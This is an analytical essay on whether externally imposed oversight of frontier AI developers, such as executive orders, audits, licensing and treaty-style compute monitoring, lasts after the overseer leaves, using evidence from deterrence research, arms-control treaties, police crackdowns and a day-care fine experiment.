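# Whether imposed oversight of AI developers lasts after the overseer leaves

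## What imposed oversight is and what it means for an overseer to leave

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which, among other things, required companies building the most powerful AI models to share safety-test results with the US government. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) that the order's work "is completed, whether or not it's rescinded", citing studies that federal agencies had already finished. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) focused instead on safety and transparency requirements for AI developers that the revocation immediately halted.

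Givens was talking about reports and Bloomberg Government about duties on companies, so their different answers to the question "did it last?" do not strictly conflict. A few definitions help to keep such meanings apart. An overseer is a body outside a developer that sets or checks rules for it, such as a regulator, a court monitor, a treaty inspectorate or an external auditor. Imposed oversight is oversight that the developer (or, in arms control, the state) did not design for itself and accepts under law, pressure or the threat of either. Withdrawal is the end of the overseer's checking, whatever the cause. Reversion is the return of conduct towards what it was before the oversight began. Reversion does not always follow the repeal of a rule, because companies may carry on as before, and it can also happen while the rule is still in force.

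It is not always clear whether oversight is imposed. In September 2026 the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on controls and audits for frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest current level of capability. No law compels the signatories, but the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), expects such commitments to shape, over time, what counts as reasonable conduct even for companies that did not sign. Congress is also a source of pressure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add audit requirements. The accord is best treated as a borderline case, imposed to the extent that the companies signed to avoid something stricter.

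### What an overseer of a frontier developer can check

The lightest form of oversight is a duty to report. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sorts the early requirements on frontier developers into four groups: notifying the government before a very large training run, describing the physical and digital security around it, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. These duties usually apply from a threshold of computing power, most often 10²⁶ arithmetic operations over a training run. Governments would rather regulate by what a model can do, but Belfield points out that they often learn this only after the company has trained the model. Under a reporting duty alone, the government learns only what the company chose to report and needs another way to check whether it is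 true.

An external audit is one form of oversight. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on non-public information. The auditor might examine how the company trained a model, how it allocates computing power and who approved which decisions, and might interview staff. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor can rule out materially significant deception. The best current audits reach only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. An AI audit today therefore still depends a good deal on the company's honesty, which affects what would change if the auditors later left.

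Licensing, or prior approval, requires the developer to obtain permission before it acts. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers three points at which a regulator could require permission: before training, before the release of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that anyone with a copy can run) and before outside customers get access over the internet. The precedents are US regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. The licensing body checks a case for safety made in advance and can refuse permission. But at most AI laboratories, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) in *Who Can Say No?*, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

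The current US federal arrangement somewhat resembles licensing, but it involves no licence. Under an executive order of June 2026, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) analyses, the government asks participating developers for access to certain models for up to 30 days before selected partners first receive them. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft of the order had required a 90-day review.

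International monitoring of training runs remains a proposal. Belfield proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to check that each country's domestic rules work and that nobody is conducting a secret run. Auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centres and might also inspect the centres. In one scheme he describes, the auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing.

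These forms of oversight have different effects when nobody is left to operate them. If auditors stop coming, the developer carries on and the last audit becomes outdated, but if a licensing body stops issuing licences that the law still requires, the work has to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a technical version of licensing, in which chips would carry out very large training runs only under a time-limited licence that an authority must keep renewing.

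### Five ways an overseer leaves

- Revocation by a new government: Trump cancelled the 2023 order on his first day back in office.
- Expiry: START, the 1991 arms-reduction treaty between Washington and Moscow, ran out in December 2009, and its missile-base inspections ended with it.
- Expulsion by the overseen: North Korea ordered the IAEA's inspectors out of the country in December 2002.
- Handover to a successor: the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records.
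- Slow loss of staff or access: from February 2021 Iran cut back what IAEA inspectors could see, without sending them home.

The ways an overseer can leave differ mainly in who decides and how much warning everyone gets. When oversight expires, the date is public from the start, and developers may change their conduct before the overseer leaves. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) raises this worry about a treaty with a fixed term. Developers who felt sure that the parties would not renew it could spend the last stretch preparing for a larger effort. Oversight that is lost slowly has no end date. The AI Safety Institute had about 30 employees in January 2025, according to *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), and in a body that small a handful of resignations could end a line of testing without anyone announcing a withdrawal.

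The categories also overlap. A handover can amount to a revocation if the successor keeps the office but stops checking, so an observer can learn very little from a change of name until the successor's work is visible.

### What can outlast the overseer

Four things can survive an overseer's withdrawal: the text of the rule, the conduct it required, the institution that applies it, and the ability to detect a breach. People who disagree about whether oversight "lasted" are often judging different items on this list.

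An order against a small AI developer illustrates how an overseer can remain in place but lose the ability to check compliance. In May 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission told Everalbum, a company with a photo app, to delete face-recognition data it had created without users' consent, along with any models built from that data. The company had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that the practical force of such orders depends on whether somebody can verify compliance independently. An agency may develop the skill to do this through continuing supervision, whereas a court that issues a single deletion order may never have it. If the Commission lost the few people able to examine a model, the Commission and its order would both remain, but it could not tell whether Everalbum had deleted everything or kept a copy.

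An institution can survive the loss of the rule that called for it. *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that the Commerce Department had created the AI Safety Institute under its own longstanding powers, so revoking the 2023 order did not close it. A rule can also remain formally in force with almost no practical effect. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, which leaves a formal obligation on a state that has since tested nuclear weapons.

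It is harder to tell whether conduct survives without the rule, and early opinions on AI differ. In American Banker's *Trump ditched Biden's executive order on AI. What changes?*, the analyst Alenka Grealish expected little change at banks, because other regulators still watch them and they care about their brands. The writer Kate O'Neill told the same publication that safety policies companies had announced in connection with the order had already disappeared. Neither remark is strong evidence. Grealish was describing heavily regulated firms that use AI, which are a poor guide to frontier developers, and a company may continue a practice after the policy behind it disappears from view.

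### Why the evidence is hard to read

AI developers have been under imposed oversight for only a few years, so most of the evidence on what happens after an overseer leaves has to come from other fields. Nearly all of that evidence has two problems.

Overseers often leave because conduct has improved. A judge, for example, releases a police department from supervision when it meets its targets. This creates a selection effect, because the organisations released are not a random sample of those supervised. In an invented example, 60 of 100 supervised organisations would keep to the rules unwatched and 40 would not. The overseer releases 50 of the 60 and 10 of the 40. A researcher who follows the 60 released organisations sees 10 of them revert, about 17%. If a new government had instead dismissed the overseer, 40 of the 100 would have reverted. Evidence from earned releases would then badly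 understate how many organisations revert when oversight is revoked.

The bias can also run the other way, because conduct varies from year to year. An overseer who leaves after an unusually good year will tend to see a worse one follow even if nothing about the organisation has changed. Expulsions are skewed differently, since a government that expels inspectors may already have decided to do what they were there to prevent. Revocation after an election looks like the cleanest test, because voters rarely choose a president based on how AI companies have behaved. But Trump also froze pending federal regulations on the day he revoked the 2023 order, as Americans for Responsible Innovation point out, so any later change in company behaviour has more than one possible cause.

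The other problem is measurement, because the overseer is often the only party collecting the data, and the data stop when it leaves. The clearest AI example concerns federal agencies' own use of AI rather than developers. A 2024 memorandum required agencies to notify people affected by AI and to let them opt out. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), the memorandum that replaced it in April 2025 kept appeals, human oversight and public inventories of AI systems but dropped notice and opt-out. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026), which compares versions of the inventory question by question, lists a question about how the agency gives notice among those removed. Some agencies may well have continued to notify people, but the inventory can no longer be used to find out.

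Even while a rule is in force, a lack of public records doesn't show whether it was followed. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records in which fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements could be confirmed as implemented. It is unclear how many of the rest agencies ignored and how many they carried out without a public record.

For frontier developers, evidence is missing from before the overseer left as well as after. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the public knows little about how companies' confidential reporting under the 2023 order worked in practice. Several of the largest companies had also made public safety commitments before Biden signed the order. If they still run the same tests today, the order may have left a lasting habit, or they might have run them even without it. Audit findings are useful only briefly, since Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion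 about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model and the software around it. The next withdrawal may be no easier to study. The government finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the following month that the government had not published it.

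### Four views of what makes imposed rules last

One view is that compliance lasts only as long as enforcement, and that those overseen return to their old conduct once they stop fearing they will be caught. A rival view is that a rule in force for long enough becomes ordinary practice, because staff, routines and customers' expectations come to depend on it. A third view emphasizes domestic institutions, and predicts that rules will last if a permanent local body, with its own legal authority and budget, can apply them without the original overseer. A fourth is that the parties have to design oversight to last before the overseer leaves, through the terms of exit and controls built into the hardware.

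## The view that compliance lasts only as long as enforcement

This view assumes that following a rule is a burden, and that the people who bear it will occasionally weigh it against the expected penalty for breaking the rule, which shrinks once nobody is checking. It does not require anyone to be dishonest. If the view is right, an overseer who has seen ten years of perfect compliance should expect no more compliance after leaving than one who arrived last month.

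### When breaking a rule pays

A party that weighs only its own gains and losses will comply as long as

pS ≥ g

where p is the chance that somebody detects a breach, S is the sanction that follows detection, and g is what the party gains from the breach. The product pS is the expected sanction. What matters is the p that the party believes in. Nagin (1998), in *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century*, reviewed studies of crime and found overwhelming evidence that people offend less when they think punishment more certain or more severe. If the belief outlives the checking, compliance can outlive it too. This is residual deterrence: compliance that continues after checking stops because the overseen still fear detection.

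An invented example shows how long compliance might last. A law requires an AI developer to run a costly safety test before each release, and skipping the test would gain the developer $20m. The overseer has a 50% chance of noticing a skipped test, and the sanction is $100m. The expected sanction is $50m, which is more than the gain, so the developer runs the test. Then the overseer loses its staff, although the law stays in force. The developer can't tell how much checking still goes on, and its estimate of the chance of being caught falls by a tenth each month. After t months the expected sanction, in millions of dollars, is 0.5 × 0.9^t × 100. This is $21.5m after eight months and $19.4m after nine, at which point the developer expects to gain by skipping the test.

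Doubling the sanction to $200m would postpone the breach only to the sixteenth month. Because the belief shrinks by a constant proportion, every further doubling would add the same delay, a little under seven months. A floor under p would make compliance permanent. If the developer always thought there was at least a 20% chance of detection, perhaps because an employee might talk, the expected sanction would never drop below $20m, even with the original $100m penalty.

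The formula treats p and S as interchangeable, which is probably wrong. Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of punishment. His evidence comes from criminal justice, but if the same holds for companies, a government that halved its inspectors and doubled its fines would weaken compliance even though pS stayed the same.

Some real sanctions on AI developers are too small for p, the probability of detection, to matter much. California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, carries a maximum penalty of $1m per violation. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, compares this with OpenAI's valuation, then $730 billion, but g, the developer's gain from a violation, is a better comparison. Gallagher also reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching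 $20 billion a year, or about $55m a day. A test that cost the company a fiftieth of one day's revenue would cost more than the maximum fine, so a developer that cared only about the fine would skip the test even if detection were certain. If developers comply with SB 53 anyway, either they care about something else, such as their reputation, or the law requires little beyond what they would have done without it.

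### Why a good compliance record can mislead

The best-known argument for this view in the study of treaties rests on the second possibility. By the mid-1990s a group of scholars had found that states mostly keep their agreements although hardly anyone punishes violations. They concluded that enforcement matters little, and that states usually fall short because the text is ambiguous, they lack capacity or circumstances have changed. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states mostly comply but reject the conclusion, because states choose which treaties to sign and tend to choose ones they can keep.

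They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district, where orchestras have cut rehearsals by 75%, and in a neighbouring district that has cut none. She finds equally few in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without considering that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

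Depth is the treaty equivalent of a piece's difficulty. Downs and his co-authors define it as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement has a small g, so a small pS is enough to sustain it. They count the first Soviet-American agreement on strategic arms as shallow because it froze land-based missile launchers at roughly existing numbers, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals as shallow because most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification. Where demands grew over time, enforcement grew as well. Members of the old world trade agreement, the GATT, used its formal sanctions only once. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, requires more of its members and authorises retaliation unless all of them object.

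Their clearest case concerns oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the limit or more. In 1978 governments instead began to require separate ballast tanks, which prevent much of the discharge. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks cost money and took up cargo space. Port authorities could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator around $20,000 a day, so both p and S rose sharply. But the case also gives a reason to doubt the enforcement view. An owner who has already paid for the tanks gains little by removing them, so g may stay low even if the port inspections end.

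The theory has other difficulties, some of which Downs and colleagues concede. The treaties of the late Cold War on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic weapons made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. They reply that these cuts may look deeper than they were, because the comparison is with a Soviet political system that was about to disappear. The reply is reasonable, but the argument could easily become circular. If every agreement that works without enforcement is later judged shallow, no evidence can count against the theory. They also grant that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for compliance than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined. By their own account, then, g often changes for reasons unrelated to an overseer.

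All of this evidence concerns states. For AI developers, it mainly suggests caution in interpreting unchanged behavior after an overseer leaves. According to Gallagher, legislators built both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act around safety frameworks that the companies write themselves, and shortly before SB 53 took effect Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to satisfy it. If California repealed SB 53 and Anthropic kept following that document, this would be little evidence of whether compliance with a demanding rule would last.

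### How fast the fear of detection fades

In the invented example, the developer's belief in p fell by 10% a month. Nobody knows the real rate for AI developers, and Nagin wrote in 1998 that researchers knew nothing about how fast such beliefs adjust even for ordinary crime. Criminologists have, however, measured how quickly offending returns after a police crackdown, which is a sudden increase in police presence, sanctions or threats of arrest aimed at one place or one kind of offence.

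In 1990 the criminologist Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 case studies of police crackdowns, 15 of which showed an initial deterrent effect. In most of the longer crackdowns that began well, the effect started to wear off after a short period, sometimes while the police were still there in force. Sherman called this "initial deterrence decay" and attributed it to offenders overestimating the risk when a crackdown begins, then learning by trial and error that they can often get away with it. Only five of the studies had data from after the crackdown, but all five found that some deterrence remained, and in two it lasted longer than the crackdown had.

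Sherman's findings support the enforcement view only in part. Fear of detection can fade while the overseer is still present, and it can persist for a while after the overseer leaves. If AI developers learn in the same way, an overseer that never finds anything may stop deterring them long before it formally withdraws.

Later studies found shorter effects. Police raids on crack houses reduced calls for help, but the reduction disappeared within two weeks. In *General deterrence and targeted enforcement*, New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General cites Australian research in which the effect of roadside breath-testing lasted at least two weeks.

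The best test of residual deterrence among these is a randomised experiment. Sorg, Haberman and colleagues (2013), in *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots*, reanalysed a 2009 trial in which Philadelphia sent 240 newly trained officers to patrol 60 violent areas on foot. While the patrols lasted, violent crime fell by 23% relative to the control areas. The effect shrank over time in areas with 22 weeks of patrols but not in those with 12 weeks. This pattern fits Sherman's account, in which offenders at first overestimate the risk of being caught and slowly correct their estimate. After the patrols ended, neither group of areas did better than the controls, even though some commanders had kept a few officers on foot, which should have made a lasting effect easier to find.

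It is doubtful how well this applies to AI developers, because some differences could make compliance end sooner and others could make it last longer. A street offender learns only from experience that patrols have stopped, but a developer's lawyers will know the date an agency closed, so belief in p could collapse in a day. On the other hand, a developer keeps records, has employees who may later talk, and can't disappear into a crowd, so a breach may come to light years afterwards. Audit experiments, which involve records and repeated reporting, are a closer comparison than foot patrols.

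### Why competition raises the gain from breach

For an AI developer, g depends partly on what other developers do. Suppose a safety test adds three weeks to every release. If every developer has to run it, all are delayed equally. If one stops, the others fall another three weeks behind it with each release. The overseer's withdrawal can therefore change both sides of the condition, since p falls when the overseer leaves and g rises once a rival stops running the test.

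A breach by the company with the most to gain can lead other developers to breach much sooner. In the invented example, a rival that could gain $40m by skipping the test, twice the original developer's gain, would profit from doing so from the third month. If its breach then raised the original developer's gain from $20m to $30m, that developer would stop testing in the fifth month instead of the ninth.

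Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that a laboratory that pauses while others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. They also cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements run for years, and obligations on that scale make a few weeks' delay to a new model expensive.

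In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht applied this reasoning to responsible scaling policies, the rules that developers write for themselves about which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, they argued that such policies on their own "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They said investors and suppliers of computing power will not keep supporting a company whose safety commitments reduce its returns, so even a company founded for safety has to act to maximise profit to stay at the frontier.

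Some later events fit the prediction. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying that the threshold did not apply to a model meant for coding. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe the company made unreasonable judgements as a result, but his remark suggests a second way for competition to weaken compliance. A developer that measures its own models can avoid a burdensome duty by finding that it does not apply, and an outsider would struggle to recognise this as a breach.

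This evidence is about AI developers, but it doesn't show what happens after an overseer leaves, because no outside body had ever enforced these policies. It shows how companies treat rules that nobody else enforces. Gallagher also draws on a project that tracks violations and weakened commitments, which helps find broken promises but is a poor way to estimate how many companies keep theirs. Competitive pressure also varies among developers. A developer with a comfortable lead has time to run a three-week test, and one whose customers ask for test results may lose more by dropping the test than by running it.

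### Whether the overseer's possible return is enough

If fear of detection sustains compliance, an overseer might preserve some compliance after leaving by making its return likely. Sherman drew this conclusion for the police and recommended short crackdowns that move from place to place, so that a department benefits from the residual effect in several areas instead of letting the initial effect decay in one. A guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that several researchers give the same advice. It suggests that police return either at unpredictable times or when offences climb back to a preset level. Follow-up crackdowns typically don't need to be as intense as the first.

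In the invented example, the threat works if the developer thinks there is at least a 20% chance of eventual detection. A 40% chance that the overseer returns, combined with a 50% chance that it then discovers the old breach, would be just enough. This seems achievable, but many withdrawals would not meet the conditions it depends on.

The prospect of later penalties can sustain compliance only if the rule stays in force while the overseer is absent. An inspectorate that loses its budget for two years can come back and penalise companies for what they did in the meantime. A president who restores a revoked order normally can't, because the companies had no duty to breach while it was revoked. They may still fear a stricter rule next time, but that is a weaker motive, because the stricter rule would fall on every developer, while a company that keeps testing after others stop bears the whole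 cost of trying to prevent it.

Another condition is that the overseer can tell when it needs to return. Police can wait for offences to reach a set level before returning because victims report crimes. A skipped safety test has no obvious victim, so an overseer of AI developers would have to rely on surprise inspections or keep some monitoring in place, in which case it has not fully withdrawn. It would also need people who can examine a frontier model. An agency that has let its testers go cannot credibly threaten to return at short notice, and developers are likely to know this because they may have hired some of those testers.

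### Compliance without an overseer

Repeated dealings can also sustain a rule when no separate body enforces it. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. Each gains when the other cuts its tariffs, but would gain more by cheating. If one cheats, the other withdraws its own concessions for a number of periods. This deters cheating when the cheat would lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation sustains a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. Beyond a cut of about 37%, even permanent retaliation would not be enough.

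According to the leading defenders of the enforcement view, compliance requires somebody who notices breaches and can penalise them, but this need not be an overseer. They suspect that the most effective enforcement is often decentralised. For an AI developer, the enforcer might be a large customer, an insurer or a supplier of computing power, because the developer will want to deal with them again.

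The longer a developer expects the relationship to last, the more this restrains it. In another invented case, a breach gains $20m at once but costs $2m in lost business in every later month that the relationship would have continued. If the relationship has a 95% chance of continuing from each month to the next, the expected loss is $38m, so the developer complies. At 90%, the expected loss is $18m, so the developer breaches. A company that expects the contest over advanced AI to be settled within a year or two has little future business to protect, and may be hard to restrain in this way.

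Retaliation between rival developers is more complicated than retaliation over tariffs. A developer could announce that it will drop its safety test as soon as a competitor does. The competitor would then gain no head start by dropping the test, which gives it some reason to keep testing if both companies would rather test than have neither test. But if both would privately prefer that neither test, the announcement encourages the competitor to stop, and the public bears the risk.

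Even willing enforcers need to see what the others are doing. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the warships of the major powers and left them to monitor each other. Downs and colleagues cite historical work showing that Japan broke the limits systematically and often in secret, that the United States missed most of these violations, and that domestic politics held back its response to the ones it knew of or suspected. The United States also converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000. Warships are at least visible from outside, whereas rival AI developers can see when a model came out and what its maker published about testing, but not whether the tests took place as described.

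## The view that imposed rules turn into ordinary practice

Organisations seldom check before each release whether they would now gain from a breach, as a developer following the condition pS ≥ g would. Once a safety test is on the release schedule, somebody runs it because that is their job, and nobody reconsiders it without a reason. On the view that imposed rules turn into ordinary practice, an overseer who stays long enough for this to happen can leave without much changing.

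### Why officials follow rules that nobody enforces

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) made this case about treaties, and they were among the scholars whom Downs and his co-authors later tried to refute. They argued that a government has few people to analyse policy, so it doesn't reassess a treaty's advantages and disadvantages unless it has convincing evidence that circumstances have changed. In the meantime, its officials follow the rule. Some may dislike it, but they usually argue about what it means, and anyone who proposes breaking it outright has a lot of persuading to do.

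Chayes and Chayes attribute most non-compliance to ambiguity, lack of capacity or the time that change takes, rather than to deliberate choice. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of the members had fully met their duty to report their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help, so a threat of sanctions would have done little for them.

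If this is right, when an overseer leaves, developers lose help with interpreting and following the rules, and they no longer face the threat of punishment. They would then return to their old practices first where a rule is vague or hard to follow, not where breaking it is most profitable. For example, a small AI developer with no biologists of its own might stop checking whether its models help people make biological weapons because a government institute no longer lends it experts.

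However, the argument about decision costs also implies that an overseer's departure can break the habit, because it is the kind of evidence that prompts a recalculation. Lawyers at every affected company write a memo when a president revokes an order, but they may not write one when an agency loses its inspectors one by one. Habit should therefore survive a quiet loss of staff better than a public revocation, even if checking falls by the same amount.

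Chayes and Chayes treat states' tendency to comply with treaties as a useful assumption, and say that nobody can verify the general level of compliance. Their case also relies on consent. States negotiate treaties, often for years, and can refuse to sign. Where violations are endemic, Chayes and Chayes suspect that the treaty never reflected the interests of those living under it. Oversight that a developer accepts only under pressure may have this problem from the start, though the developer's attitude could still change later. Simmons, in a 1998 review of research on compliance, notes that scholars who attribute compliance to shared norms do not exclude coercion as a way of spreading those norms.

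### How an outside rule becomes an organisation's own

Harold Koh, a scholar of international law, described such a change of attitude in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997). One party challenges another's conduct, the two argue about what the rule means, and the resulting interpretation gradually enters the challenged party's laws, policies and habits. Koh uses "compliance" for conduct meant to gain a reward or avoid a penalty, and "obedience" for following a rule the actor has adopted as its own. In his terms, an overseer's exit removes the reason for compliance but leaves obedience intact.

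For an AI developer, the process might begin when a regulator asks why the company tested a model before its final round of training but not after. The company's lawyers reply that the law doesn't require a second test, the regulator disagrees, and the company eventually adds one to its release checklist. Two years later, a new engineer follows the checklist without knowing about the dispute. Koh's account depends on repeated exchanges, so an overseer who left after one would probably have little lasting effect.

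For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding and illegal parking, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who felt they ought to obey the police and courts reported breaking the law less, even after Tyler allowed for how likely they thought punishment was. They were much more likely to feel this way if they thought the authorities used fair procedures. Tyler relied on self-reports, and people who respect the law may be less willing to admit to breaking it. If the finding carries over to developers, an overseer's behaviour while present affects what happens after it leaves, and people who resent an imposed reform, as some police officers do, are less likely to keep it going.

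### What could keep a safety test going

A developer might keep running a test because the testing system already exists, because its staff have a stake in it, or because its leaders believe the test is right. People who say a rule has "become normal" often don't specify which of these reasons they mean, although the reasons lead to different predictions.

A testing system costs a lot to build and less to keep. Once a company has built one, it saves less by stopping, though the money already spent should not in itself affect a rational company's decision. In the earlier invented example, the developer gained $20m by skipping a test. If an existing test system cuts that gain to $4m, breach becomes profitable only from month 24 instead of month nine.

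That may be too optimistic for AI. A tanker's separate ballast tanks last for the life of the ship, but a test designed for one generation of models may reveal little about the next. The developer has to keep paying for new tests, and each time it could decide not to. Having a testing system also doesn't shorten the three weeks that the test adds to a release. If most of the gain from a breach comes from reaching the market before a rival, already having the system will not reduce that gain much.

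Staff may defend a practice even when it is expensive. Chayes and Chayes cite the first decade of the GATT, when many of the officials who attended its meetings had helped draft it and would have been embarrassed to break their own rules. A developer's head of safety testing is in a similar position, since her budget and reputation depend on the company taking the tests seriously.

But staff also have an interest in finding that their employer is following the rule. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, while Congress insisted that it respect the traditional reading of a treaty that banned testing components of such defences. The Defense Department set up a legal unit, nominally independent of the programme, to review each planned test against detailed internal rules. According to Chayes and Chayes, the unit applied the rules conscientiously.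 It concluded that the items to be tested could not work as components, usually because of limits on their power or design that outsiders could not necessarily observe. No Soviet lawyer had seen the rules, which were classified. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted the same reasoning from the Soviet Union.

A developer's internal safety team could end up in much the same position after an overseer leaves. Its members would keep reviewing models in good faith while their interpretation of the rule shifted towards what the company needed.

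Belief should be the most durable basis for a practice such as testing, because it does not depend on how convenient the test is or who holds a particular job. It is also the hardest basis to identify from outside. A company will run a test whether it believes in the test or merely finds it convenient, and an observer can tell which is true only when the test becomes inconvenient, for instance when it would delay a release that a competitor is about to match.

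### What frontier developers have done without a legal duty

The best-documented practice is publishing a safety framework. The research organisation METR compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies began to publish them in September 2023. Around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, but at least eight of the twenty that had promised one had not. The practice therefore spread before California's SB 53 took effect, although companies could see legislation coming.

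The twelve frameworks have less in common than their number suggests. All of them describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the framework. Nine give conditions for holding back a release, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven include plans to test models in a way that brings out their full capabilities. Eleven cover the security of model weights, which is expensive but also protects the company's own property. Promises that could make a company fall behind its competitors are less common, and Anthropic, one of the eight with conditions for halting development, has since dropped its pause commitment.

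Low cost and staff interest explain this pattern better than belief does. Once a company has written a framework, keeping it on the website costs little, and some employees have the job of maintaining it. If belief were the main reason companies kept their frameworks, they would keep the expensive promises too. This inference isn't conclusive, because a company could believe in testing and still doubt that pausing alone would do any good.

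Chayes and Chayes would probably be more optimistic about weak early commitments. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer required governments only to cooperate on research, exchange information and harmonise policies. Two years later they agreed to halve their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 to phase them out by the same date. Safety frameworks could become stricter in the same way, but a company can use its update procedure to loosen a commitment as easily as to tighten it.

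There is less evidence about other practices. Many major releases come with a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, risks and test results. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. In May 2024 it had dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control future AI systems, less than a year after announcing it. Two decisions at one company don't establish a trend, but they suggest that neither system cards nor safety teams were secure. A contract with an outside evaluator may be even easier to drop, because the developer can let it expire without an announcement.

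All of this is weak evidence about whether imposed rules turn into ordinary practice, because developers adopted most of these practices themselves, some of them after public promises such as the White House commitments of 2023, and legislators later wrote parts of them into law. Supporting the view requires cases in which the law came first.

### When a penalty weakens the motive to comply

Imposing a rule might also damage a developer's existing motives. Suppose a company tests its models out of concern for the public, and a new law then fines companies that skip the test. Managers may come to think of the test as a way to avoid the fine. If the overseer later leaves and the concern does not return, the company will test less than it did before the law.

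The best-known evidence for this effect comes from day-care centres. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten private centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. It was 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four had no fine. At the start of week 17 the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the count continued for another four weeks. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the published counts.

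| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first weeks of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 13–16, last weeks of the fine | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended, at least for the four weeks that the researchers observed.

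Gneezy and Rustichini suggest more than one explanation. The parents' contract did not specify what would happen if they came late, so they may have worried that the centre would do something serious, such as excluding the child. They learned from the fine that the worst outcome was a charge of 10 shekels, and its removal gave them no reason to expect anything worse. This explanation fits the enforcement view, since the parents lowered their estimate of the sanction. The better-known explanation is that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy, which displaced their sense that they ought to be on time.

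The two explanations suggest different remedies for AI rules. If the parents were learning about penalties, a low published maximum, such as the one in SB 53, could reassure developers who had feared an unknown, harsher response. A bigger fine might then solve the problem. But if the fine displaced the parents' motives, a bigger fine would work only while it was in force.

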